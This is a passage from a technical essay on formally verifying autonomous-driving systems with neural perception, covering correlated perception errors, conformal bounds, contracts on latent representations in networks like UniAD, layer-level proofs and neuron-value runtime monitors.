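A car that travels at 20 m/s and makes ten perception estimates a second moves 2 m between estimates, so a 10 m buffer before the last safe braking point gives it five chances to detect an obstacle. If each estimate misses with probability 0.001 independently of the others, all five miss with probability 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a network that doesn't recognise a grey mattress on grey asphalt will probably fail again a tenth of a second later. In the worst case, whenever one estimate misses they all do, and the probability that all five miss is 0.001.

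Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the worst case when they argue that the car is safe. They assume independence only to show that the car is unsafe, which follows if it misses its target even under that optimistic assumption.

The taxiing analysis is less cautious. In one published version of the model, the system aborts after ten rejected images in a row. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so if images are independent, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If one patch of glare causes all ten rejections, the probability could be as high as 17.9%. The small abort probability that Păsăreanu and colleagues report therefore depends heavily on how much consecutive images differ.

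Light is an obvious cause of lasting errors. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the taxiing images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the highest probability of straying too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps, for a plane that almost always starts in the centre and heading straight:

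| Light | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure treats the light as changing at random at every step. It is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. Separate tables for bright and dark solve this problem, but they still treat the errors within each kind of light as independent from one step to the next, so they don't account for a worn stretch of centre line that confuses the network for ten steps in a row.

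Conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error bounds from past data, allows for correlated frames by treating a whole drive as one sample. Engineers record the largest perception error in each of N drives and sort these values in ascending order. For a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 drives and α = 1%, this is the 990th value. A new drive is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its largest error stays within the bound with at least 99% probability. The drives must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but frames within a drive can depend on each other in any way.

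An older approach calculates a separate error bound for each time step and combines them with the union bound. To keep the total failure probability within 1% over 100 steps, each bound may then fail with a probability of only 0.01%, which makes the bounds too loose to be useful. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the vehicle's states into regions, because errors often depend more on the state than on the time. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed. Each region gets its own error bound and a share of the permitted failure probability, and a separate program computes every state the vehicle can reach under these bounds. In tests on a simple simulated hill-climbing car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, the computed sets were significantly smaller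 than with bounds that vary over time.

This handles related frames properly, but bounding rare failures still requires just as much data. For α = 1%, the method needs at least 99 drives before it can give any bound. For α = one in a million, it needs at least 999,999 drives, and more if several regions share the permitted failures.

### Modules that change each other's scenes

An ordinary contract holds for every situation that satisfies its assumption, whichever planner brought the car there. The probability in a probabilistic contract is an average over situations, so it depends on the planner, which affects how often each situation occurs.

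Suppose, using invented numbers, that perception misses 0.1% of obstacles when the car approaches them below 15 m/s, and 2% at higher speeds. With the old planner, the car approaches 5% of obstacles at the higher speeds, so perception misses about 0.2% overall. A new planner satisfies its own contract but raises that share from 5% to 40%. Perception now misses about 0.9% of obstacles, more than four times as many, although its code is unchanged.

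This weakens one of the main benefits of contracts, the freedom to replace one module without testing the others again. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of the conformal method above, requires all recorded drives to use the same controller as the finished system and leaves the case of a different controller to future work. Dividing the states into regions doesn't remove the requirement, because the chance of a large error in a region also depends on how often and how long the vehicle is there.

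A cautious alternative is to use the worst rate instead of the average. In the invented example, perception misses at most 2% of obstacles whatever the planner does, provided that the rate within each speed range is constant.

Watson and colleagues prove a rule of this kind for conditions that change in an unknown order. It starts from a set of permitted starting conditions, such as "the plane is probably near the centre". Suppose that from any of these, each kind of stretch, bright or dark, leads to an error with probability at most ε and otherwise leaves the plane in the permitted set again. Then k stretches in any order lead to an error with probability at most

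1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This is assume-guarantee reasoning over time, since each stretch guarantees what the next one assumes. But the bound grows quickly, reaching 63% after 100 stretches when ε = 1%. An expert also has to list all the conditions in advance, and each condition requires a test set for the network.

### From the simulator to the road

The confidence these methods provide applies only to the population that the testers sampled. Vin and colleagues state that their test results are valid for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. If a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in the simulator and 1% on the road, more simulation only makes the testers more confident in the 0.1% figure. In the quadcopter experiments, enlarging the image buffer was enough to invalidate a measured rate.

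The taxiing analysis uses real images, but it still assumes that its 11,108 images are representative and that conditions won't change. In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu addresses unrepresentative data by calling the method an average-case analysis: "the system should be safe at least in this average case!" The method is therefore a good way to reject a system. If a plane is estimated to have a 55% chance of straying in the dark, it needs a better network even if the estimate is inexact. A low estimate is harder to rely on, because including conditions missing from the data could raise it.

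Pasareanu suggests handling unfamiliar inputs with a detector that recognises them during operation and triggers a fail-safe action. The detector can miss some of these inputs, so its failure probability must be added to those of the other modules. Testers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to measure how often it fails, but they can collect only the kinds they have already thought of.

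## Why contracts on latent representations break down

Every contract so far has constrained a quantity that has a true value in the world, such as the gap to an obstacle or the class of a road user. The parts of a jointly trained network instead pass each other vectors, which have no such true value. Engineers can write a logically sound contract for such a vector, but they can't check either part without the other, and replacing either one invalidates the proof.

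### What the parts of UniAD pass to each other

UniAD, the jointly trained network mentioned at the start, is a well-documented example. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a "conceptual turning point" for the field. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) describes how an encoder turns the car's camera images into a grid that covers the road as seen from above. Four parts then track road users, map the lanes, forecast motion and forecast which areas will be occupied, and a planner outputs the path.

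| From | To | What crosses the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Every later part | 200 × 200 grid cells, 256 numbers in each |
| Tracker | Both forecasting parts | 256 numbers for each road user, plus its position |
| Map part | Motion forecast | 300 vectors of 256 numbers |
| Motion forecast | Planner | Six vectors of 256 numbers for the car's own options |
| Occupancy forecast | Planner | A map of occupied cells |
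| Planner | Control | Six positions over three seconds, in metres |

The grid alone contains 10.24 million numbers for an area of about 102 m by 102 m. Hu and colleagues chose vectors over bounding boxes around cars because they reduce the effect of errors from earlier parts of the system and can encode how road users affect each other.

The map of occupied cells is the only readable quantity the planner receives from the earlier parts. A final step uses this map to push the path away from occupied cells, but it balances clearance against staying near the original path, so it doesn't rule out a collision.

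Hu and colleagues train UniAD in two stages, which they describe in their supplement. They first train the tracker and the map part, then train all five parts together on the sum of the five task losses. In the second stage they freeze the encoder to save memory, so the error signal from the plan reaches the tracker but not the layers that process the images. UniAD therefore isn't strictly trained end to end.

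With all its parts, UniAD planned a path that hit another road user in 0.43% of cases on average, compared with 0.77% for a version trained only to plan. These figures come from recorded drives, in which the plan never moves the car. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that nobody had demonstrated UniAD in a closed loop, where each plan affects what the cameras see next.

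Newer designs still train the parts jointly but arrange them differently. According to *ALN-P3* (2025), PARA-Drive and DriveTransformer run the parts in parallel. *UniTeD* (2026) finds that a unified version of perception and planning scores 2.8 points higher than a separate version on a 100-point planning benchmark. It attributes the gain to more information shared between the two and to fewer accumulated errors.

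### The contract that survives

Treat everything the planner receives as one long vector z. Let f(x, e) be the vector that the earlier parts, called the encoder from here on, produce in world state x and environment e, and let π(z) be the planner's output. For each state there is a set of vectors that lead to a safe plan:

S(x) = {z : π(z) is a safe plan in state x}

The contract for the encoder is then

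for every x and e in the operational design domain, f(x, e) lies in S(x)

If the encoder meets this contract, every plan is safe. It is a perception contract with M(x) = S(x), and also the most permissive one, because any vector outside S(x) produces an unsafe plan. (UniAD's tracker carries vectors over from one image to the next, so a full version would use sets of sequences, as the weakest assumption for the taxiing plane did.)

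The contract algebra works with sets of any kind, so it doesn't require behaviours to be readable. Refinement and composition still hold for latent representations, and so does the union bound for contracts that hold with a stated probability. The difficulty is in checking whether f(x, e) lies in S(x).

### No true value to test against

When perception outputs a distance, a tester can check it against the measured gap without running the planner. When it outputs a latent vector, the definition of S(x) allows only one test, which is to feed the vector to the planner and see whether the plan is safe. This tests the whole chain from camera to path, so even with the contract, the tester cannot check perception separately from the planner.

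The split saves no work here because S(x) contains the planner's full response to every possible vector. The same happens in the basic rule when M₂ itself serves as the assumption. A contract such as "the distance is within 2 m" saves work because it omits almost everything about perception.

Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) note in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that an interface document has to define the exchanged data, their semantics and their timing. UniAD's developers could specify the data, which are vectors of 256 numbers, and the timing, for which the supplement gives a rate of 1.8 images per second on one Nvidia A100 processor. They could describe the semantics only as whatever makes the planner plan well.

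One could try to replace S(x) with a simpler condition, such as "within a small distance of the correct vector". This requires a correct vector, which one design provides. *DriveAdapter* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) starts with a planner trained separately in a simulator on true maps of the scene. For any simulated scene, it can feed this planner the true map and record the vectors inside the planner. It then trains small added networks, called adapters, to reproduce those vectors from camera and lidar data.

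A tester could measure how far the adapters' vectors are from the recorded ones, but nobody knows how close they must be for safe driving. The recorded vectors also depend on the planner's weights, so a different planner would give different ones. A jointly trained planner such as UniAD's has no such reference because it has never worked from a true map. The argument about missing meaning follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on an experiment.

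### The same driving with different numbers

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, the gap to an obstacle in tens of metres and the obstacle's distance to the left in metres. Engineers write a contract requiring the first number to be at most 4.2 when the true gap is 40 m.

Now change the encoder so that it rotates its output (u₁, u₂) before passing it on:

z₁ = 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂

z₂ = 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂

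Change the planner so that it first undoes the rotation, with u₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and u₂ = −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. The car then drives exactly as before in every situation. The contract on the first number, however, gives different verdicts. In each of these cases the true gap is 40 m:

| What the encoder has estimated | Original output | Contract | Rotated output | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m, 1 m to the left | (4, 1) | Holds | (1.6, 3.8) | Holds |
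| 60 m, 1 m to the left | (6, 1) | Broken | (2.8, 5.4) | Holds |
| 40 m, 3 m to the right | (4, −3) | Holds | (4.8, 1.4) | Broken |

After the rotation, the contract accepts a dangerous 20 m overestimate and rejects a correct estimate. Engineers who knew the rotation could repair the contract by requiring 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ to be at most 4.2. But training doesn't show which rotation it has produced, and it doesn't favor the one in which the first number is the gap.

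Any transformation that the planner can undo leaves the driving unchanged. Whether two trained networks of the same design can actually differ in this way depends on the layers at the interface:

- **Reordering** works in nearly every network. If two entries swap places and so do the weights that read them, nothing else changes. A vector of 256 entries has more than 10⁵⁰⁶ orderings.
- **Rescaling** works for the common type of unit that outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. One can multiply such a unit's output by any positive number and divide the weights that read it by the same number.
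- **Rotation** fails for those units, because the cut at zero applies to each entry separately. It works where one purely linear layer feeds another. It also works inside the attention layers from which UniAD is built, which compare two vectors by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. That sum stays the same if both vectors rotate together.

Normalisation layers and other fixed operations in a real network rule out some of these changes, but reordering the entries alone is enough to invalidate a contract that sets a range for each entry.

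Real driving networks can represent the same scene with very different values. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares two lidar detectors, PointPillar and VoxelNet, by adding up the absolute values in each grid cell. Cars and other objects appear as low values in PointPillar's grid and as high values in VoxelNet's. A contract that required "a high value wherever there is a car" would suit VoxelNet and fail for PointPillar, though both detect cars. The detectors have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate a pure change of coordinates, but it does show that the values mean little on their own.

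### Retraining changes the safe set

S(x) depends on the planner's weights, so the set changes with every update to the planner. A vector that was safe before an update may be unsafe afterward, even if the encoder hasn't changed. By contrast, a contract that limits a distance error to 2 m stays the same when the planner changes.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from research on cars that share by radio what they perceive. The receiving car merges vectors from other cars with its own, so it has to use numbers that another network produced. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, varied the network in the other cars and scored detection from 0 to 1. Without sharing, the score was 0.602.

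| Network in the other cars | Sharing latent features | Sharing boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | 0.815 | 0.781 |
| Same architecture, weights from another point in training | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| Different architecture | 0.571 | 0.723 |

Latent features gave the best result when all the cars had identical weights. Using weights from another point in the same network's training removed almost two thirds of the benefit. Some of that loss may reflect a weaker detector, because the score for boxes also fell, by 0.090 compared with 0.138 for latent features. With a different architecture, using latent features from other cars gave a worse result than using nothing from them, while boxes from the same cars still helped.

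The experiment took place in a simulator and swapped networks between cars rather than between the parts of one car. It is still fairly direct evidence for the problem with updates because, as Xu, Li and colleagues point out, different software versions within one company can cause the same mismatch.

*CoDS* (2025) lists three remedies for this mismatch: retraining the other cars' encoders, building a special merging module, and adding adapters that translate one network's vectors into another's. *STAMP* (2025) comes closest to a standard, defining a shared "protocol" representation and giving each car one adapter that translates into it and another that translates back. A manufacturer could freeze such a protocol, much as it freezes the format of an object list, and retrain everything else around it.

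That would solve much of the stability problem, but a safety contract needs a limit on the worst-case translation error, and training an adapter only reduces its error on the training data. STAMP says that exact equivalence is "neither feasible nor necessary" when the sensors differ. That is probably right for good average detection, but a safety proof would need to identify which of the remaining differences can make the planner miss a pedestrian. *INTACT* (2026) observes that these methods still require a learned step to make two sets of features compatible. INTACT avoids translating whole grids by having the receiving car send specific queries about places on the road.

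UniAD's second stage freezes the encoder and retrains the later parts. Retraining the planner this way keeps the vectors in the grid the same, but not S(x).

### Parts that correct each other's errors

Joint training lowers the total loss, and the total is the same whichever component corrects an error. The car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s needs 43.3 m to stop. Suppose its encoder always represents the gap as 5 m shorter than it is. The planner can learn to brake only when the represented gap falls to 38.3 m. The true gap is then 43.3 m, so the car stops in time.

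If a team then corrects the encoder's error, the vehicle becomes dangerous. The planner still waits until the encoder reports 38.3 m before braking, but that is now the true gap, so the car hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h. With a written contract, the old encoder would have failed its own check earlier, and the planner's team would have had no reason to compensate for its error. In a jointly trained network, neither part has its own requirement to meet, because training evaluates only their combined result.

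UniAD is designed to correct some errors. Its motion forecast starts from the tracker's imperfect positions, so Hu and colleagues adjust the training targets to be physically reachable from those positions. In their ablation, this lowered the average forecasting error by 5%. In one published scene, the tracker misses a fast car approaching a junction and a stationary car that is giving way, but the planner still gives strong weight to both cars' locations in the grid. Hu and colleagues count this as robustness, and it is for the passenger, but for a safety argument it means that the plan doesn't depend on the list of tracked cars in the way a reader of that list would expect.

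The evidence for harmful compensation is thinner. The weights in that scene show where the planner looked, but they don't prove that looking there changed its path, and Hu and colleagues selected the scene as a success. Joint training didn't lower the tracker's accuracy score either, presumably because the tracker keeps its own loss. The score was 0.358 with all the parts and 0.348 when the tracker was trained alone. But across the whole benchmark, the tracker's recall was only 0.467, so it missed more than half of the road users, while the planned paths led to a collision in 0.31% of cases. Many of the missed road users were surely far away or irrelevant. Still, a contract that required the tracker to find every car would fail constantly and be a poor test of whether the plans were safe.

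### Which vectors the road can produce

To prove that a planner is safe, engineers need to know which inputs it may receive. For readable inputs, they can choose limits that cover the whole operational design domain, such as gaps from 5 m to 200 m and speeds up to 130 km/h, but they cannot work out such limits for a latent vector from their knowledge of road traffic.

A simple contract records the lowest and highest value of each entry in the latent vector and requires the planner to be safe for every combination in between. Suppose two entries both rise from 0 to 10 as the gap to the car ahead grows. Real scenes then produce only nearly equal pairs, such as (3, 3) or (8, 8). But the contract also covers (0, 10), where one entry indicates a car at the bumper and the other an empty road. The planner was never trained on such a pair and may output anything, so the proof fails on an input that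 never occurs in real scenes.

The alternative is a tighter region around vectors that occurred in recorded drives. One proof for a waypoint network from Audi starts from such a region. The risk is that an unusual scene can produce a vector outside the region, where the proof doesn't apply. More data has limited benefit because there are so many possible vectors. Splitting the range of each of 256 entries into two halves gives about 10⁷⁷ combinations, while the larger training set for DriveAdapter had 2 million images. Real vectors occupy only a tiny fraction of those combinations, but no one has described that fraction.

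This objection also rests on argument. Ullrich and colleagues describe driving scenes as an open long-tailed distribution, in which rare situations are numerous and new ones keep appearing. Their point applies to object lists as well, but an engineer can test how the planner handles a lorry that blocks the whole road by typing a 15 m long object into the list. To obtain the corresponding latent vector, the engineer first needs an image of the lorry. In one of UniAD's published failures, a large white trailer fills the road and the tracker gets its size wrong.

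### Which side caused the crash

Suppose a car with a latent interface crashes because its plan was unsafe. By the definition of S(x), the vector lay outside the safe set, so the encoder violated its contract. Every unsafe plan leads to this conclusion, whatever its cause, because the planner's own behaviour defines the set. A planner that ignored pedestrians would have very small safe sets, and the encoder would violate its contract by producing vectors outside them.

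One can also write the contract the other way round, taking the encoder as given and requiring the planner to output a safe plan for every vector the encoder produces. Under this contract, the planner is at fault in every such crash. Both contracts state the same condition, that π(f(x, e)) is safe in state x, so no evidence from the crash could favour one contract over the other.

The encoder is at fault if it outputs the same vector for an empty road and for a road with a grey mattress on it, because no planner can then distinguish the two. Investigators could establish this by comparing the vectors. More often, the two vectors differ slightly and the planner responds to the wrong part of the difference. It is then a matter of opinion whether the encoder should have made the difference larger or the planner should have been more sensitive to it.

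To find a faulty part, mechanics usually replace one part with a known good one and try again. The experiments with shared features suggest that this would often fail here, since a working encoder with different weights produces vectors that the old planner can't use. Kapse says more generally that the source of an error in an end-to-end system is often hard to identify. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, investigators could see from the logged classes and forecasts that the software had discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

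### Loops between modules that anyone can read

Proving modules safe separately can be difficult even with readable interfaces. Ullrich and colleagues argue that such proofs will become insufficient, even where each passed value is permissible, because the modules increasingly depend on each other in both directions. They distinguish three levels of awareness, which are perceiving objects, understanding what the situation means and projecting how it will develop. Each level can improve the others. For example, a system that detects it is near a school can search harder for children, and what it finds changes its assessment of the situation.

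A street and a motorway can have similar amounts of free space ahead. On the street, a school bus is waiting and children may step out between parked cars. On the motorway, there is a queue in the right-hand lane. A detector measures the same free space in both cases, but driving through at the permitted speed is reasonable only on the motorway.

Suppose the software misclassifies the school street as an ordinary road. It then uses little computing time to check the gaps between the parked cars, detects no children there, and treats this as evidence that the road is ordinary. "Ordinary road" and an empty list of pedestrians are both permitted values, so every interface check passes in every cycle even though the car is driving too fast.

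Strictly speaking, this shows that a check for permitted values is too weak a contract. The sound rule for circular assumptions requires correct values, not just permitted ones. But its guarantee holds only until a module in the loop produces a wrong value, and a learned module eventually will. From that cycle on, both modules' assumptions are false, so neither contract requires anything of its module. The contracts would need a further clause limiting how long a wrong estimate can last. For example, the clause could require the perception module to search the gaps between parked cars at least once a second, regardless of its current estimate of the street.

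Ullrich and colleagues support their argument with a review of designs rather than an experiment. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, and suggest extending an existing method that defines interfaces through data. Zhang, Li and colleagues provide an example of the trend that Ullrich and colleagues describe. In *Perception in Plan*, they deliberately couple perception and planning more closely than in the usual sequence, where planning follows perception.

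### The case against readable interfaces

Developers who prefer latent vectors can answer that a readable interface discards information the planner needs, and the DriveAdapter experiments support them. DriveAdapter's separately trained planner takes a top-down map of lanes, vehicles and traffic lights. Jia and colleagues gave it different inputs in the CARLA simulator and measured a driving score, which is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and other offences.

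| What the planner received | Driving score |
|---|---|
| True map from the simulator | 74.2 |
| Map predicted from camera and lidar | 8.9 |
| Predicted vector for a layer deep inside the planner | 39.0 |
| Predicted map, corrected by adapters | 34.8 |
| The same, with adapters that also read the latent grid | 61.7 |

With the predicted map, the car completed 93% of the route, but penalties for its offences removed more than 90% of its score. Predicting a latent vector instead of the readable map more than quadrupled the score. When the adapters could read the latent grid as well as the map, the score rose from 34.8 to 61.7. A developer who insists on the readable map to make a proof possible may therefore have to use a system that drives much worse.

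The same table supports a second reply, that readable interfaces have unwritten assumptions too. The map's format was clear, and both sides followed it. But the planner had only ever received true maps, so it relied on an accuracy that nobody had guaranteed, and the predicted maps were blurred and incomplete. Boxes have a similar problem with their confidence scores. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that some detectors give systematically higher scores than others, so a car that merges boxes from different detectors may favor the wrong one. People also cause such gaps. In a German research project with four prototype vehicles, Schubert and colleagues found that it was often unclear what information the teams needed about an interface for performance data.

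The first reply is strong, and nothing in contract theory answers it. The second is true but helps latent interfaces less than it seems to. When the engineers discovered that confidence scores differed between detectors, they could specify that 80% of detections scored 0.8 should be correct. They adjusted each detector to that standard on public data and changed how the car merges boxes. The result for detectors with different architectures rose from 0.723 to 0.784. Jia and colleagues could likewise measure how far the predicted map was from the true one. In both cases the hidden assumption became a number that one team could check without the other's network. An assumption hidden in a latent vector may be just as important to the planner, but there is no such standard for checking the encoder.

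## Proofs that start from a layer inside the network

Nobody can say in advance which entries of a latent vector encode a bend in the road, but a small classifier can learn to recognise the bend from the whole vector. Engineers can then write a contract in terms of the classifier's output, so that the contract doesn't depend on which entries encode the bend. They must retrain the classifier whenever the encoding changes.

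### The Audi waypoint network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network that Audi developed as a standby for a conventional perception system. It takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the vehicle to follow. The researchers wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". But a bend is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, and such a network can contain millions of neurons (another word for units), far too many for a complete proof. They therefore analysed only the last few layers:

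1. Choose a layer near the output. The earlier layers turn the image into a vector of neuron values at this layer, and the later layers turn the vector into a waypoint.
2. Run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the chosen layer. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that they always will.
3. Have people label the training images according to whether the road bends right. Train a small second network to predict the label from the layer's values alone, until it is correct on every training image.
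4. Search the recorded range for a vector that the classifier labels "bends right" and that the later layers turn into a forbidden waypoint. If there is none, the statement holds for every image whose vector lies in the range and which the classifier recognises as a right bend.
5. While the car drives, compare each new vector with the range and raise a warning if it falls outside.

The search in step 4 uses integer programming, which solves systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A unit that cuts off its sum x at zero isn't linear, but it becomes linear once the solver has fixed whether the unit is on or off. The solver gives each unit a variable a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and requires the unit's output y to satisfy

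y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + M(1 − a), y ≤ Ma

where M is larger than the size of any sum that can occur. With a = 1, these inequalities force y = x. With a = 0, they force y = 0.

In contract terms, the later layers assume that the vector lies in the recorded range. No one proves that the earlier layers guarantee this, so the monitor has to check it for each image. Engineers could avoid this by computing a range guaranteed to contain the vector for every possible combination of pixels. But that range also covers images of pure noise, and Cheng and colleagues report that the search then always finds a violation on some image that experts reject as unlike anything on a road.

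A separate range for each neuron was often too loose as well. In some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons. These bounds exclude impossible pairs such as the earlier (0, 10).

Using training images from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, they proved that, under these conditions, the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in that case, which seems the more likely mistake and would also take the car off the road. They suspect a weakness in the network itself. The search can't confirm this because it returns a vector without an image, and perhaps no road scene produces that vector.

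The method failed at step 3 for traffic in adjacent lanes, where the trained classifier did about as well as random guessing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the late layers of a network with a small output tend to discard information the output doesn't need. Engineers could cut the network at an earlier layer, where the other cars may still be represented, but the solver would then have more layers to analyse. They can state requirements only about what the chosen layer still encodes.

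### What the proof is worth when the classifier errs

A classifier that is perfect on the training images will still make mistakes on new ones. Cheng and colleagues divide all images into four cases, each with its own probability:

| | Road bends right | Road doesn't bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs "bends right" | α: the proof applies | β: the proof applies needlessly |
| Classifier outputs "no bend" | γ: the proof doesn't apply, but should | The rest: no claim to prove |

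Images in the β case make the proof harder to find but don't invalidate it. The proof leaves out the γ images, which show right bends, so the safety claim holds only with probability 1 − γ. Even this weaker claim requires the network to give acceptable outputs on the images used to train the classifier.

Because γ is a share of all images, it can be small even when the proof leaves out a much larger share of the images for which the claim matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of images show right bends and the classifier misses 2% of those. Then γ is 0.001, and the claim holds with probability 99.9%. But the claim matters only in right bends, and there the proof leaves out one image in 50. A car that processes ten images a second and takes ten seconds to drive through the bend will process, on average, two images that the proof leaves out. The network may still output a good waypoint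 for them, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

γ also includes the errors of the earlier layers. Suppose that low sun makes these layers map an image of a right bend to a vector typical of a left bend. The vector lies within the recorded range, so the monitor raises no warning. The classifier outputs "no bend to the right" and the later layers steer left, yet the proof remains formally correct. The proof replaces tests of the later layers, which are the easier part. Engineers were originally worried about perception errors like this one, and they can measure γ only by testing with labelled images, which again takes millions of images if the errors are rare.

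### Monitors on neuron values

The range monitor was a by-product of this kind of proof, according to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023). Other work, such as *Outside the Box* (2019), uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs without any proof. The range monitor checks values inside the network, unlike the monitor for the taxiing aeroplane, which checks the perception system's estimates.

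If N training scenes and a new scene are exchangeable, the ranking argument from conformal prediction bounds the monitor's false alarms. Any one neuron's new value falls outside its recorded range with probability at most 2/(N + 1), so with 256 neurons and 100,000 separate scenes, the probability of any alarm is at most about 0.5%. Missed alarms have no such bound, because an unfamiliar scene can easily produce a vector inside the range.

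An older monitor records which neurons are on and which are off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes both kinds of monitor as one algorithm, which extends its record to include each training image. On-off patterns are much stricter. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) reports a test on traffic signs in which the strictest setting flagged about 33% of the images, although the network misclassified only about 3%. At those rates, at least nine in ten alarms are for images that the network classified correctly, and a car that slowed down for each alarm would make little progress. Looser settings accept more patterns. The monitor in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also records patterns from misclassified images, so it can return "uncertain" as a third verdict.

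### Reusing a proof after fine-tuning

When the monitor finds images outside the range, developers will want to widen the range and adjust the network, and either change invalidates the proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reduce the work of repairing it by keeping the intermediate results. While a verifier proves the original network safe, it computes for each layer i a set Sᵢ that contains every vector the layer can output. These sets form a chain of contracts within the network, in which each layer assumes that its input lies in one set and guarantees that its output lies in the next. After fine-tuning, the old proof still works if

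for every x in Sᵢ, the new layer i + 1 outputs a vector in Sᵢ₊₁

and if the ends of the chain still fit the permitted inputs and outputs. Each check involves a single layer, so computers can run them all in parallel. If the network stays the same and only the input range grows, it is enough to show that the first two layers still produce vectors in S₂.

In a small example by Cheng and Yan, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and adding up the ranges layer by layer gives an upper limit of 12 for a unit in the second layer. If both inputs may rise to 1.1, the same calculation gives 12.4, which is above the old limit. But this calculation assumes that two units in the first layer can reach their maximum together, although one needs a high first input and the other a low one. Integer programming accounts for this and finds a true maximum of 6.2, so the old limit of 12 still holds, and so does the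 rest of the proof.

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. In four cases, rechecking a wider input range took 0.16% to 5.3% of the time the original proof took. Rechecking a fine-tuned network took 4.2% to 37.5% of that time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The safety property held each time.

But the proof began after the convolution layers, which process the image, because the verification tools couldn't handle the complete network. The researchers froze those layers during fine-tuning. If developers retrain them as well, the recorded ranges no longer describe the vectors that reach the later layers, and developers have to collect new ranges before they can prove anything. The savings therefore apply only to small updates of the later layers.

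Reuse can also fail to save time when the network doesn't change. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines proofs that a classifier keeps its answer when someone alters a few pixels. Each choice of pixels needs its own proof, but a verifier can stop early if the vectors at some inner layer fall into a box for which it has already completed the rest of the proof. A box has to be wide to cover many cases, but a wide box leaves many units undecided between on and off, and the proof from that box tends to fail. The benefit of reuse varied widely between networks and training methods. The paper's tool, which decides where to place the boxes and whether to use any, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier reuse technique.

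### How large a network verifiers can handle

The number of undecided units also largely determines which networks a verifier can handle. A unit whose sum is always positive or always negative over the inputs being considered behaves linearly and adds little work. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases to check or force the verifier to approximate. Few units are undecided when the inputs are slight variations of one image, but a great many are when the inputs cover the full variety of road scenes.

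The network sizes quoted for verifiers therefore mean little unless the property being checked is also stated. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems, with limits of six hours per set and 24 GB of graphics memory. The networks ranged from a 300-unit collision-avoidance system for aircraft to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical problem is to determine whether small changes to one given image can alter its label, so a "safe" result for VGG-16 covers only images very close to that one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which again compared scalability and speed on standard hardware. The test networks that Das and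 colleagues used in 2026 had seven layers of 200 units, or 1,400 units in all.

By comparison, UniAD's grid alone holds 10.24 million values, more than 7,000 times the number of units in those test networks. The region that a proof must cover is another obstacle. VGG-16 is a large network too, but a contract for driving has to cover every scene in the operational design domain, a vastly larger region than the surroundings of one picture. Cutting the Audi network near its output avoided both difficulties but left nearly all of perception outside the proof.

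### Requirements written in words

Training a new classifier for every property requires labelled images. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) instead take the concepts from CLIP in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. CLIP is a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors and gives a picture and its caption similar directions. To find the direction for "metallic", they average the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They measure the strength of a concept in a picture as the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the concept's vector.

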